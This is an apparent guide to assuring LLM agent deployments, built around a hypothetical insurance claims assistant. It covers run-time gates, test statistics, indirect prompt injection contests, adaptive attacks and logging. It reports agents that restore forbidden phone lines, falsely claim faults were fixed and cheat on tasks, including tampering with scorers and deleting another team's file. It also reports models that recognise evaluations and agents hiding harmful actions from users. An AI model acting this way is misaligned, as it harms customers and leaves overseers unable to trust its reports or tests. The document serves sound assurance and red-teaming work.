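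Rules about meaning are poorly suited to enforcement outside the model. Koch considers a rule suitable for enforcement at run time if it is precise, takes little judgement to apply and depends on facts that software can observe before the action. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" scores high on these criteria, while "Supplier ranking should remain fair" scores low, and Koch leaves the latter to careful design, periodic audits and human review.

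### Do strict gates make agents useless?

In one test of a gate, Yu and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when no attack was under way.

| Simulated setting | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace chat | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Office email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel booking | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Shop customer service | 52.4% | 50.2% |
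| Airline customer service | 39.2% | 47.6% |

Only the two largest losses are clearly more than chance. In the chat setting, the gate allowed the agent to act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. Much of the normal work there involves things the agent finds by reading, such as an article that a colleague has posted. The gate could not distinguish that link from one an attacker had planted.

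The gate seems to have helped at the airline. A forbidden change makes the task fail, so when the gate refuses one, the agent gets another chance to complete the task. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, which is unlikely to be chance, though the gain on single attempts could be. Yu and colleagues work for the company that makes the gate, and the company has not released the code. But Reddy and colleagues found similar gains with their own gates. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with the small model and from 61.2% to 71.6% with GPT-5.2.

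Almost all of the small model's gain came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it refused. A gate for baggage rules was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. A deployer should therefore count wrong refusals separately for each rule.

The £500 limit should do little to hinder the claims assistant, because smaller payments pass without delay and nearly all of Allianz's spoiled-food claims would fall below it. A rule that allowed payments only to payees the customer had named would hinder it more, since a plumber's bank details may appear only on the invoice. Yu and colleagues' banking gate blocked a legitimate bill payment for that reason.

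### The three constraints

A gate can ensure that the system stays within the payment limit, as long as the conditions for an exact guarantee hold. The company first has to decide whether the limit applies to each payment or to each claim, and route refunds and vouchers through the same gate.

For the email rule, a gate can guarantee that no email with an attachment is sent unless someone has approved that file for that recipient, but it can't guarantee that the approver read the file. The company also has to decide what counts as an attachment, because a link to a shared document, or a medical letter pasted into the body of the email, would disclose the same information as an attached file.

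Gates do little to enforce the confidentiality rule. The company can restrict the assistant to one customer's files while it handles their claim, which removes some opportunities for a leak. But those files may mention a neighbour, and if one burst pipe leads to two claims, the assistant may need both customers' files. A gate of the kind Tallam proposes could send every outgoing message to staff for review once the assistant has opened a second customer's file. After a flood, staff might have to review the messages to whole streets, and the gate still couldn't identify which ones disclosed confidential information.

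## Evaluations of the system as deployed

To find out how often its assistant reveals one customer's information to another, the insurance company has to run the assistant and read what it writes. In an *evaluation*, the company first decides what counts as a violation, then runs the assistant on a set of test cases and counts the violations. This count is a suite result. Deriving a risk bound from it requires further assumptions about where the test cases came from and how they relate to each other.

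### The provider's benchmark scores

Model providers publish scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The scores measure the model with the provider's choice of prompt and tools, on tasks that have little to do with household claims. The insurance company has its own prompt, documents, tools and permissions, and no public benchmark includes its repair-booking service or its rule about neighbours. A good score may be a reason to pick a model, but it is not evidence that the claims assistant stays within its constraints. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* accepts leaderboard benchmarks as a starting point but warns that they rarely translate directly to real use.

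Test results can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. A provider's own chat product may have safeguards that are not active on the developer interface, which the insurance company uses. The company therefore can't assume that safeguard tests of the chat product apply to its assistant, unless somebody has run the same tests through both the chat product and the developer interface.

### What deployers and testers learned in Singapore

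The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, began a pilot in February 2025 that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. An outside firm had to do the testing, and had to test the whole application, not only the underlying model. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for offensive or dangerous content. They mostly wrote test cases for the particular use, and many added simulated edge cases.

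The participants found it easy to compute scores but had more trouble deciding what to test and working out what the results meant. Nobody had a suitable set of test data ready. The AI Verify Foundation breaks the design of a test into four choices, which the insurance company might make as follows for its confidentiality rule.

| Choice | For the confidentiality rule |
|---|---|
| Risk | A message tells one customer something about another customer's claim |
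| Metric | Share of test conversations with at least one such disclosure |
| Dataset | Conversations based on closed claims, with names and addresses replaced, including pairs of claims from the same building |
| Evaluator | A second language model reads every message, and staff read all those it flags and a random sample of the rest |

The pilot's participants most often had people or a second language model judge the results. People can't review everything at scale, but many participants warned that model judges make mistakes and need checking against human verdicts. The foundation also recommends checking the steps inside an application, and considers this necessary for agents. For example, the claims assistant might write a harmless reply to the customer while emailing the neighbour's file to a builder.

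Testers had trouble getting access to the applications. Ten of the testers used their own platforms, which they found hard to install inside a deployer's network in the time available, so they relied on an outside connection or on data the deployer exported. The AI Verify Foundation reports that in at least two cases the deployer gave the tester access to a staging environment, a separate copy of the application used for testing. The insurance company would need such a copy so that test payments don't reach a real plumber. The copy should match the live assistant in every part, because otherwise the company will have tested a different deployment.

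Most of the 17 applications had a person checking their work, and only five served users outside the organisation, so the pilot provides less evidence about an assistant that pays customers without human review. A successor, described in OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), has been running since July 2025. The successor's published case studies include customer service and finance, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

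### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the company runs *n* tests and finds no violations. Assume the assistant has the same unknown probability *p* of a violation in each test, and the tests are independent, so the result of one does not change the probability of a violation in another. The probability of finding no violations in *n* tests is then (1 − p)^n.

A large *p* makes a clean run unlikely. At 95% confidence, the company can rule out every value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

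p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large *n* this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support the claim "at most 0.1%", the company needs 2,995 clean tests. A busy assistant might take 10,000 actions a day, so a violation rate of 0.1% would still mean about ten violations a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the violation rate (95% confidence) | Violations a day at that limit, in 10,000 actions |
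|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

It would take about 11 million tests without a violation to support a claim that the system commits no more than one violation a year. Testing alone is therefore a poor way to support a claim that something almost never happens, and the company should use a gate wherever the constraint allows one.

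The actual rate may be far below the limit, or zero. The 95% refers to the method, which would produce a clean run less than one time in 20 if the true rate were above the limit. This protection fails if the company repeats the test until it gets a clean run. An assistant with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests cleanly. With fresh tests for each attempt, the company would have a better than even chance of at least one clean run within 14 attempts. An auditor should therefore ask for every run, including abandoned ones.

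If the tests turn up one violation, the company can still support the same 0.1% limit, but it needs about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995. If it rewords the prompt to fix the fault, it has a new deployment and has to start counting again. It should also use new cases, because it wrote the new prompt with the old ones in mind.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator recognises every violation. Suppose the model judge finds only 80% of disclosures, and it finds none in 2,995 conversations. The limit of 0.1% then applies to disclosures the judge would find, and the limit for all disclosures is 0.1% divided by 0.8, or 0.125%. The company can estimate the judge's miss rate by planting known disclosures among the messages and counting how many the judge misses.

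### Test cases and real use

A risk bound applies to use that resembles the tests. Suppose the company draws 2,995 old claims at random, and one claim in 200 requires the assistant to open two customers' files. The sample will contain about 15 of these. If the assistant passes all 15, its disclosure rate on such claims could still be as high as 18%.

This hardly matters in a quiet month, when two-file claims are rare, but in a week of floods they might make up a quarter of all claims. The test results would then be compatible with disclosures in 4.5% of all claims, which is 45 times the limit that the company quoted. The company could test two-file claims as a separate group, where 300 cases without a disclosure would bring the limit for that group down to 1%. The report should also state the mix of claims in the tests, so that readers can compare it with the mix during a flood.

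A random sample of ordinary customers does not cover attackers, who search for inputs that make the assistant misbehave. Deliberate attacks therefore need separate tests.

### Four tries at the same task

Companies often run each test several times, because a model's output is partly random. The repeats make the sample look larger than it is. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) analysed 456 recorded runs, four on each of 114 tasks, in which an AI agent handled customer service for a simulated telephone company. One of the company's rules allowed at most one tool call per message. It applied in every run, and the agent never broke it.

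The formula gives an upper limit of 0.66% with *n* = 456 and 2.6% with *n* = 114. Huang uses 2.6% and calls 0.66% optimistic, because the four tries at a task are *clustered*. If something in a task provokes a violation, it will tend to do so on every try, and four clean tries at a harmless task provide little evidence about the other tasks. In the extreme case, where the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the three repeats add no information.

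The repeats usually add some information, so the best figure may lie between 0.66% and 2.6%. But when every run is clean, we can't tell from the results how similar repeated runs of the same task are, so the cautious figure of 2.6% is the one to quote.

Tests can be clustered even when no two are identical. Suppose an employee of the insurance company writes 20 conversations, and a program turns them into 600 by changing names, streets and amounts. The limit is 0.5% if all 600 are counted as independent, but 14% if only the 20 originals are counted.

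### What outcome scoring passed

The agent in Huang's study ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, and GPT-4.1 simulated the customer. Both models are old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The study is more useful for its comparison of several ways of checking the same runs.

The runs come from τ²-bench, a public benchmark whose *outcome scoring* checks whether the agent reached the right final state and took the required actions. Huang added three more checks, one at a time.

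| Check | What it looks for | Runs flagged | Total flagged so far | Flagged by no other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | A wrong result or a missing required action | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | A breach of any of 19 written rules | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support check | An action or claim that the agent's own findings do not support | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Monitor | Early signs that a run will fail | 183 | 407 | 6 |

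The rules came from the telephone company's policy and troubleshooting guide, and people checked their wording. Huang excluded a twentieth rule, about message format, from these counts because the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs.

In one run, the agent looked up a suspended phone line and read that its contract had ended. The policy forbids restoring such a line. After the customer paid an overdue bill, the agent restored the line anyway, then passed the case to a human colleague. Outcome scoring checked only for the handover, so the run got full marks. The agent made this mistake in 30 of the 32 runs where it was possible, and outcome scoring passed 22 of those 30.

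In another run, the agent broke none of the rules. It read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes of data, said that plenty was left, and then sold the customer another gigabyte for $2. The sale was within the size limit and the agent had checked the price, but a customer only needs a top-up when their data has run out. The support check compares each such action with what the agent had already found. Most of its flags were for a simpler problem, which was claiming at the close that a fault was fixed when no diagnostic had succeeded. This was true of 123 of the 181 such claims that a fault was fixed. Outcome scoring had passed 71 of the 117 runs that the support check flagged.

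The monitor, a small statistical model, learned from examples of runs that outcome scoring had marked as failures. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs marked this way, but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. Its agreement with outcome scoring does not independently confirm those scores, because it learned from them. When Huang trained it on the restoration rule instead, it flagged 22 of the 30 restorations, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

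The four checks flagged none of the remaining 49 runs. Those runs may contain kinds of fault that the checks do not cover, so Huang does not count them as compliant.

All the checks were simplified versions of published methods, run on recordings from one simulated business, and the 20 rules are one reading of its policy. Better tools would change the exact counts, but the restorations are a problem for any deployer that tests only results. If the insurance company checks only whether the assistant settled each claim correctly, a run in which it also told the customer about the neighbour's leak will pass. The company needs a separate check for each constraint, applied to everything the assistant did during the run.

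### A ledger of requirements

Huang collects the results in a ledger. Each entry records a requirement, the deployment it concerns and the strength of evidence needed to satisfy it, which can be an exact guarantee, a clean suite result or a risk bound. A requirement is *established* if the evidence meets that standard. It is *addressed but not established* if one of the methods in use could settle it but the evidence falls short. It is *unaddressed* if none of the methods could settle it.

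| Requirement | Evidence needed | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rules, such as reading the bill before requesting payment | Clean suite result | Established for these runs | Each rule applied, and the agent never broke it |
| Thirteen other rules, including the ban on restoring lines with ended contracts | Clean suite result | Addressed, not established | The agent broke each one at least once |
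| The ban on restoring those lines, with a gate in place | Exact guarantee | Established under stated assumptions | The gate refuses every such request, provided all requests pass through it |
| A low probability of breaking any rule in real use | Risk bound | Unaddressed | None of the methods in use could supply one |
| No restoration when a contract has really ended, whatever the database says | Exact guarantee | Unaddressed | No check can see past the database |

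The ban on restorations appears twice because adding a gate creates a different deployment. Huang tested the gate by replaying the recorded requests through it, and it refused all 30. But nobody ran the agent with the gate in place, so nobody knows what the agent would have done after a refusal. The ledger therefore has no evidence on the other 19 rules for the gated system, including the seven that the ungated agent kept. If the insurance company evaluates its assistant and then installs the payment gate, it should run the evaluation again.

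An "unaddressed" entry shows an auditor a gap that a long list of test results could otherwise hide. Huang also separates a check that ran and found nothing from one the company has set up but not yet run. However, the ledger can list only requirements that someone has written down. If the insurance company has never considered whether the assistant may tell a landlord about a tenant's claim, the ledger will have no entry for it.

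### Adding risk bounds together

A customer may want to know the chance that the assistant breaks any of its constraints. Under Huang's rule, the upper limits for the individual constraints are added to give a limit on the combined risk, and the chances that each limit is wrong are added too. If constraint *j* has a limit ε_j at confidence 1 − δ_j, the probability of breaking at least one constraint is at most the sum of the ε_j, with confidence of at least 1 minus the sum of the δ_j.

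Suppose the insurance company has a gate for payments but not yet for email. It has tested the email rule on 2,995 claims and the confidentiality rule on 600. The tests were independent, and the system broke neither rule.

1. The payment gate contributes zero, as long as its assumptions hold.
2. The email tests contribute 0.1%, at 95% confidence.
3. The confidentiality tests contribute 0.5%, at 95% confidence.
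4. The combined limit is 0.6% per claim, at a confidence of at least 90%.

To state the combined limit at 95% confidence, the company would need to establish each bound at 97.5% confidence. That takes about 3,700 email tests and 740 confidentiality tests, all without a violation.

Adding the bounds works even if the violations are related, because the combined risk is never higher than the sum. It is lower if the assistant tends to break both rules in the same conversation. But all the bounds must concern the same deployment and the same pattern of use, so the company must run both sets of tests with the payment gate in place. A suite result can't go into the sum unless the company can show that the suite represents real use.

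A low rate of bad outcomes can't replace a bound on violations either, because a run can violate a constraint and still pass outcome scoring. The violation rate is at most the rate of failed outcomes plus the rate of violations in runs that pass. The company has to measure the second rate separately, because repeating the outcome test doesn't measure it. In the telephone study, that rate would have to include the 22 restorations in runs that outcome scoring passed.

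### Right once and right every time

Repeated tries do little to enlarge a sample, but they measure consistency well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between one success and consistent success ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

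Small error rates compound when a system has to be right repeatedly. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, is right four times in a row 89% of the time and 20 times in a row only 54% of the time. At that rate, an assistant that must get 20 steps right to handle a claim would mishandle nearly half of its claims.

Kelly and colleagues chose families of questions in which at least one of five models had failed the original question at least once in four tries. The error rates are therefore higher than they would be on a random selection of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. This matters to the insurance company if its customers send photographs of damage or scanned invoices.

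The company should measure a constraint by consistent success, because a customer who gets no answer about the neighbour's leak can ask again in other words. It could word each sensitive question four ways, ask each version several times, and count the case as failed if any reply discloses something it shouldn't. It should report the share of cases that fail beside the rate of disclosure per conversation. A disclosure rate of 1% of conversations could come from a few cases that fail on almost every try, or from many that fail occasionally. The first pattern suggests a problem in those files that the company can find and fix.

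### Tests that a model can recognise

An evaluation predicts how an assistant will behave in real use only if it behaves the same way in both, and models can often tell them apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The best overall was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, so current models may well do better.

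The test measures whether models can recognise an evaluation. It doesn't show whether they do so without being asked, or whether they behave differently when they do. Evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which altering models' internal signs of recognising a test changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Yet adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test, because it may do so without writing about it. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activations.

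According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A deployer can't do this because it has only black-box access.

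The insurance company can still use Li and colleagues' method, which needs only the ordinary interface. It would mix its test conversations with real ones and ask the model to tell them apart. It has an advantage over the researchers, who had to assemble real conversations from public sources. They found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, and they recommend using transcripts from the same model family as the model under test. The company's own records meet that condition as long as it has not changed providers.

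If the model can't tell the test conversations from the real ones even when asked, it is unlikely to be recognising the tests unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. If it can tell them apart easily, the company should look for the clues, perhaps customers who never make spelling mistakes or policy numbers that all end in 000. Staff can also read a random sample of real conversations and compare the disclosure rate with the rate in the tests. Some leaks don't depend on whether the model recognises a test. For example, a software fault can put the wrong customer's file into the prompt as easily in a test as in real use.

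### Reporting an evaluation and repeating it

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for tests that software runs and marks. The draft is intended for readers including technical staff at deployers, and covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, but considers them particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

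NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the second draft, AI 200-2, published in August. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own aims, which suits the insurance company better than a ready-made benchmark does. Public comments closed on 6 October. A company that follows either draft can tell an auditor how it planned its tests, but both drafts are voluntary guidance and set no pass mark.

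An evaluation also goes out of date, because an agent can get worse without anyone editing it when a document index grows stale, a permission expires or the provider updates the model. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that legal staff at a large aerospace company had built for themselves. When asked, nobody could say how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly, or who would be told.

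Levy and Berger propose a written list of conditions an agent must meet to count as ready for use, checked on a schedule and after every relevant change. For the claims assistant, the list might include access to the current policy documents, a working connection to the approvals database and a clean result on a short set of confidentiality tests. A short set catches only large changes, because 100 clean tests a week can't rule out a disclosure rate of 2%, so the company would still need the full evaluation after a new model version or a rewritten prompt.

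A prototype reached the expected verdict in all six invented scenarios it was tried on, each with a single problem. Six scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would miss a fault. The prototype reports a condition as "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to check it. In one scenario, it could not determine whether a source document was current, so it did not rate the agent as ready and specified which test the owner should run.

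## Red-team reports

An evaluation built from ordinary claims tests how the system handles ordinary customers. In a *red-team exercise*, testers instead act as attackers and adapt their approach to the system's responses. The red-team report records what they tried and what happened.

Suppose testers try 500 times to get a neighbour's details out of the claims assistant and succeed 40 times. The testers picked inputs they expected to cause a disclosure, so the 8% success rate isn't the rate at which the assistant discloses details to ordinary customers. It is also a poor measure of security, because a tester who finds a weakness early can raise the figure by exploiting it repeatedly.

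A single successful attempt proves that the assistant can break the constraint. If all 500 attempts fail, the report shows only that these testers did not get the assistant to break it with the time and budget they had. The company can't put the 500 into the formula for a run of tests with no violations, because the attempts are not a random sample of what other attackers would try.

### Public contests

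Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one from March and April 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several model developers sponsored. Each scenario gave an agent a job, simulated tools and written rules, and participants tried to make it do something forbidden. They could write to the agent directly or use *indirect prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email.

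Participants got every model to break its rules on every type of behaviour they targeted. They succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they wrote to the agent directly and in 27.1% when they used indirect injection. That difference matters for the claims assistant because it reads letters and invoices from strangers.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that allowed only indirect attacks. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave its user a final reply that concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

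| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the successor, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants were not running out of attacks. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. But an attacker with one particular goal may have a much lower chance, since participants never succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

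The rules also favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployments.

Newer models have replaced most of those tested in both contests, but the contests continue. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the successor between late 2025 and August 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet in October, with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for another contest, held from 16 to 27 November, in which the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. The tasks differ between contests, so these figures don't establish a trend, but some attempts still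 succeeded against every model.

### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to distrust a company's report that none of a thousand known attacks worked against its assistant. The paper tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but in these tests most failed more than 90% of the time.

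Two of the defences worked by changing how the prompt presented trusted and untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who found a successful attack in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

A fixed list of attacks is a test suite with hostile inputs, and it is worth rerunning after every change to catch old weaknesses that have come back. But passing it is little evidence that the assistant would withstand an attacker who studies it, so testers should know the defences and have time to look for ways round them.

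These results also strengthen the case for gates, which don't rely on the model to resist an attack.

### What a ranking of models tells a deployer

Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That part is therefore an evaluation rather than a red-team exercise. It covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

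Cheating here includes tampering with the software that scores a task and crossing a boundary to finish the task. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

A gap as wide as that between 0.8% and 62.8% is a sound reason to prefer one model to another, but small gaps mean much less. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the models also depends on the hazard. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. The ranking for that hazard is probably more relevant to an assistant that reads strangers' letters.

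Neither ranking gives the insurance company a rate for its own system, because the system's prompt and surroundings can change the model's behaviour. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four of the models cheated more when prompted not to.

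Other agents can also affect whether a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat they saw had been accepted, 94% cheated. If the insurance company chose the top-ranked model and then let several copies share their notes, it could infer little from the ranking about how they would behave together.

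### Rules between agents

A deployer with several agents also writes rules about how they work together. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested the effect of such rules by changing one at a time while keeping the models and the task the same. In each game, three agents decided how much of their resources to contribute towards a shared target. If they fell short, the rule determined who dropped out, and dropping out represented an agent being throttled or shut down. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models and five rules.

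Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents under that rule, and worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%.

The rule's wording also mattered. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent dropped out 22% of the time when the rule did not name who would bear the loss and 81% of the time when it named the poorest agent, although the payoffs were identical.

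The method can be applied to claims handling, but the percentages can't, because the game is much simpler and its agents could not talk to each other. Suppose the insurance company gave fraud checks and payments to separate agents, with a rule that suspends whichever agent is holding up the queue. Testers could vary that rule and check whether the fraud agent starts to pass claims it should stop. Chen recommends repeating the procedure whenever the model, prompt, resources or rule changes.

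### What a report has to state

| Item | What the report should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Versions of the model, prompt, tools, permissions and gates | The findings apply to this deployment only |
| Access | What the testers could see and change, and whether they knew the defences | Real attackers may know more than the testers did |
| Effort | Number of testers, their experience, hours and budget | A week's work by two beginners is weak evidence of resistance |
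| Success | What counted as a violation, and who judged it | A narrow definition can hide real disclosures |
| Attempts | Every attempt, including failures, sorted by goal | A selection of attempts can support almost any rate |
| Fixes | What the company changed after each success, and the results of retests | An attack may still work after the fix |
| Money | Who paid, who chose the testers and who could edit the report | The payer may want a particular result |

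Dziemian and colleagues' paper is a good example of how to report several of these items. It describes what the attackers could see, how two automated judges decided whether an attack had succeeded, and how unevenly participants spread their effort, and it names the sponsors. Some of its authors work for companies whose models were in the contest, though the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

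The same paper shows why a report must count every attempt. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes are 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of attempts.

Testers need to retry an attack several times after a fix, because attacks can fail by chance. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed although nobody had fixed anything. If an attack works half the time, a single retry will fail half the time even if the fix did nothing, but five retries in a row will all fail only about 3% of the time. The testers also need time to attack the fix itself.

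A full report may contain working attacks, so the company shouldn't give it to every customer who asks. It could give buyers the counts and conditions, and let an auditor read the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Dziemian and colleagues made a similar compromise when they published 95 attacks that had worked on one openly available model but not on any closed model, and shared others with the developers and government institutes.

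### Skill and permission

Many deployers will object that they have nobody who can do this work, and the objection has some merit. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. But he also thinks a student from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

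A deployer can also hire testers, or start from the test environment that Dziemian and colleagues released. The insurance company's fraud investigators know what fraudsters ask for, though they may know nothing about language models.

The provider's terms may also forbid attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and if the provider suspended the company's account, the live assistant would stop working. The company should ask for written permission that names the test account, the dates and the kinds of attack. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, when the company's bargaining position is strongest.

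If the provider refuses, the company can test without the model, as it can when it tests a gate. A tester takes the model's place and sends the harness whatever tool requests they like, which shows what an attacker could do with complete control of the model. The tester needs no skill at manipulating models and sends nothing to the provider. If the tester can't open a second customer's file, no cunning letter can get the model to open it through the same tools. The test can't show how easily an attacker could take control, or what the model would reveal from files it is allowed to read.

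### Attacking the confidentiality rule

One scenario in the 2025 contest tested a constraint much like the insurance company's third. A medical clerk agent had access to 100 patients' records, and its prompt forbade it to look up or reveal any records except the current user's. The look-up tool took a patient's number as input, and the prompt told the agent whose number to use. In the published example, the agent looked up and disclosed another patient's record. Across all the confidentiality scenarios, attackers succeeded in 7.8% of sessions when they wrote to the agent directly and in 29.8% when they used indirect injection.

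The insurance company would run its exercise on a separate copy of the assistant with invented customers. Each customer's file would contain a detail found nowhere else, such as an unusual name for a dog, so that a simple search could catch word-for-word leaks. Staff would read the messages to catch paraphrased leaks. Some testers would write as customers, while others would supply letters and invoices for the assistant to read. An attack would succeed if the assistant passed one customer's information, in a message or tool call, to someone with no right to it.

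Suppose two testers spend ten days on this and make 1,500 attempts, nine of which succeed. In six of the nine, the assistant opens the file of someone unconnected with the claim. The company changes the permissions so that the harness opens only files linked to the current claim. The testers then repeat each of the six attacks 20 times without success, and a tester who takes the model's place can't open an unrelated file either.

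In the other three successful attacks, a burst pipe had damaged two flats and the assistant needed both customers' files. The company reworded the prompt, but one of the three attacks still worked in two of 20 tries.

The company can now state that the assistant cannot open unrelated customers' files, provided every file request passes through the new check. It must also state that the assistant can disclose a neighbour's information when two claims share a cause. The company can't quote 0.6% (nine divided by 1,500) as its disclosure rate.

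## Logs: what they prove and what they leave out

Evaluations and red-team exercises usually run on a copy of the assistant. To find out what the live assistant did, an auditor needs its *logs*, the records that software writes as events happen. The harness usually writes an agent's log, which is convenient because the harness handles every message and tool request, but a fault in the harness can then corrupt both the action and the record of it.

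### What an entry should hold

Suppose the claims assistant pays a joiner £520 after a manager has approved the payment. A useful entry would hold the following.

| Field | Example | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:20:07 | Which rules and approvals applied |
| Versions | Model requested, model reported by the provider, prompt 31, payment policy 4 | Which deployment acted |
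| User | The customer signed in on claim 1055 | For whom it acted |
| Tool | Payments | What kind of action it was |
| Details | £520.00, the joiner's account, claim 1055 | What exactly the assistant did |
| Authorisation | Approval A-88, with the manager's name and the expiry time | Who allowed it |
| Result | Bank accepted, reference P-20417 | Whether it happened |

The auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) also records both model names, because the name requested may not correspond to a stable model.

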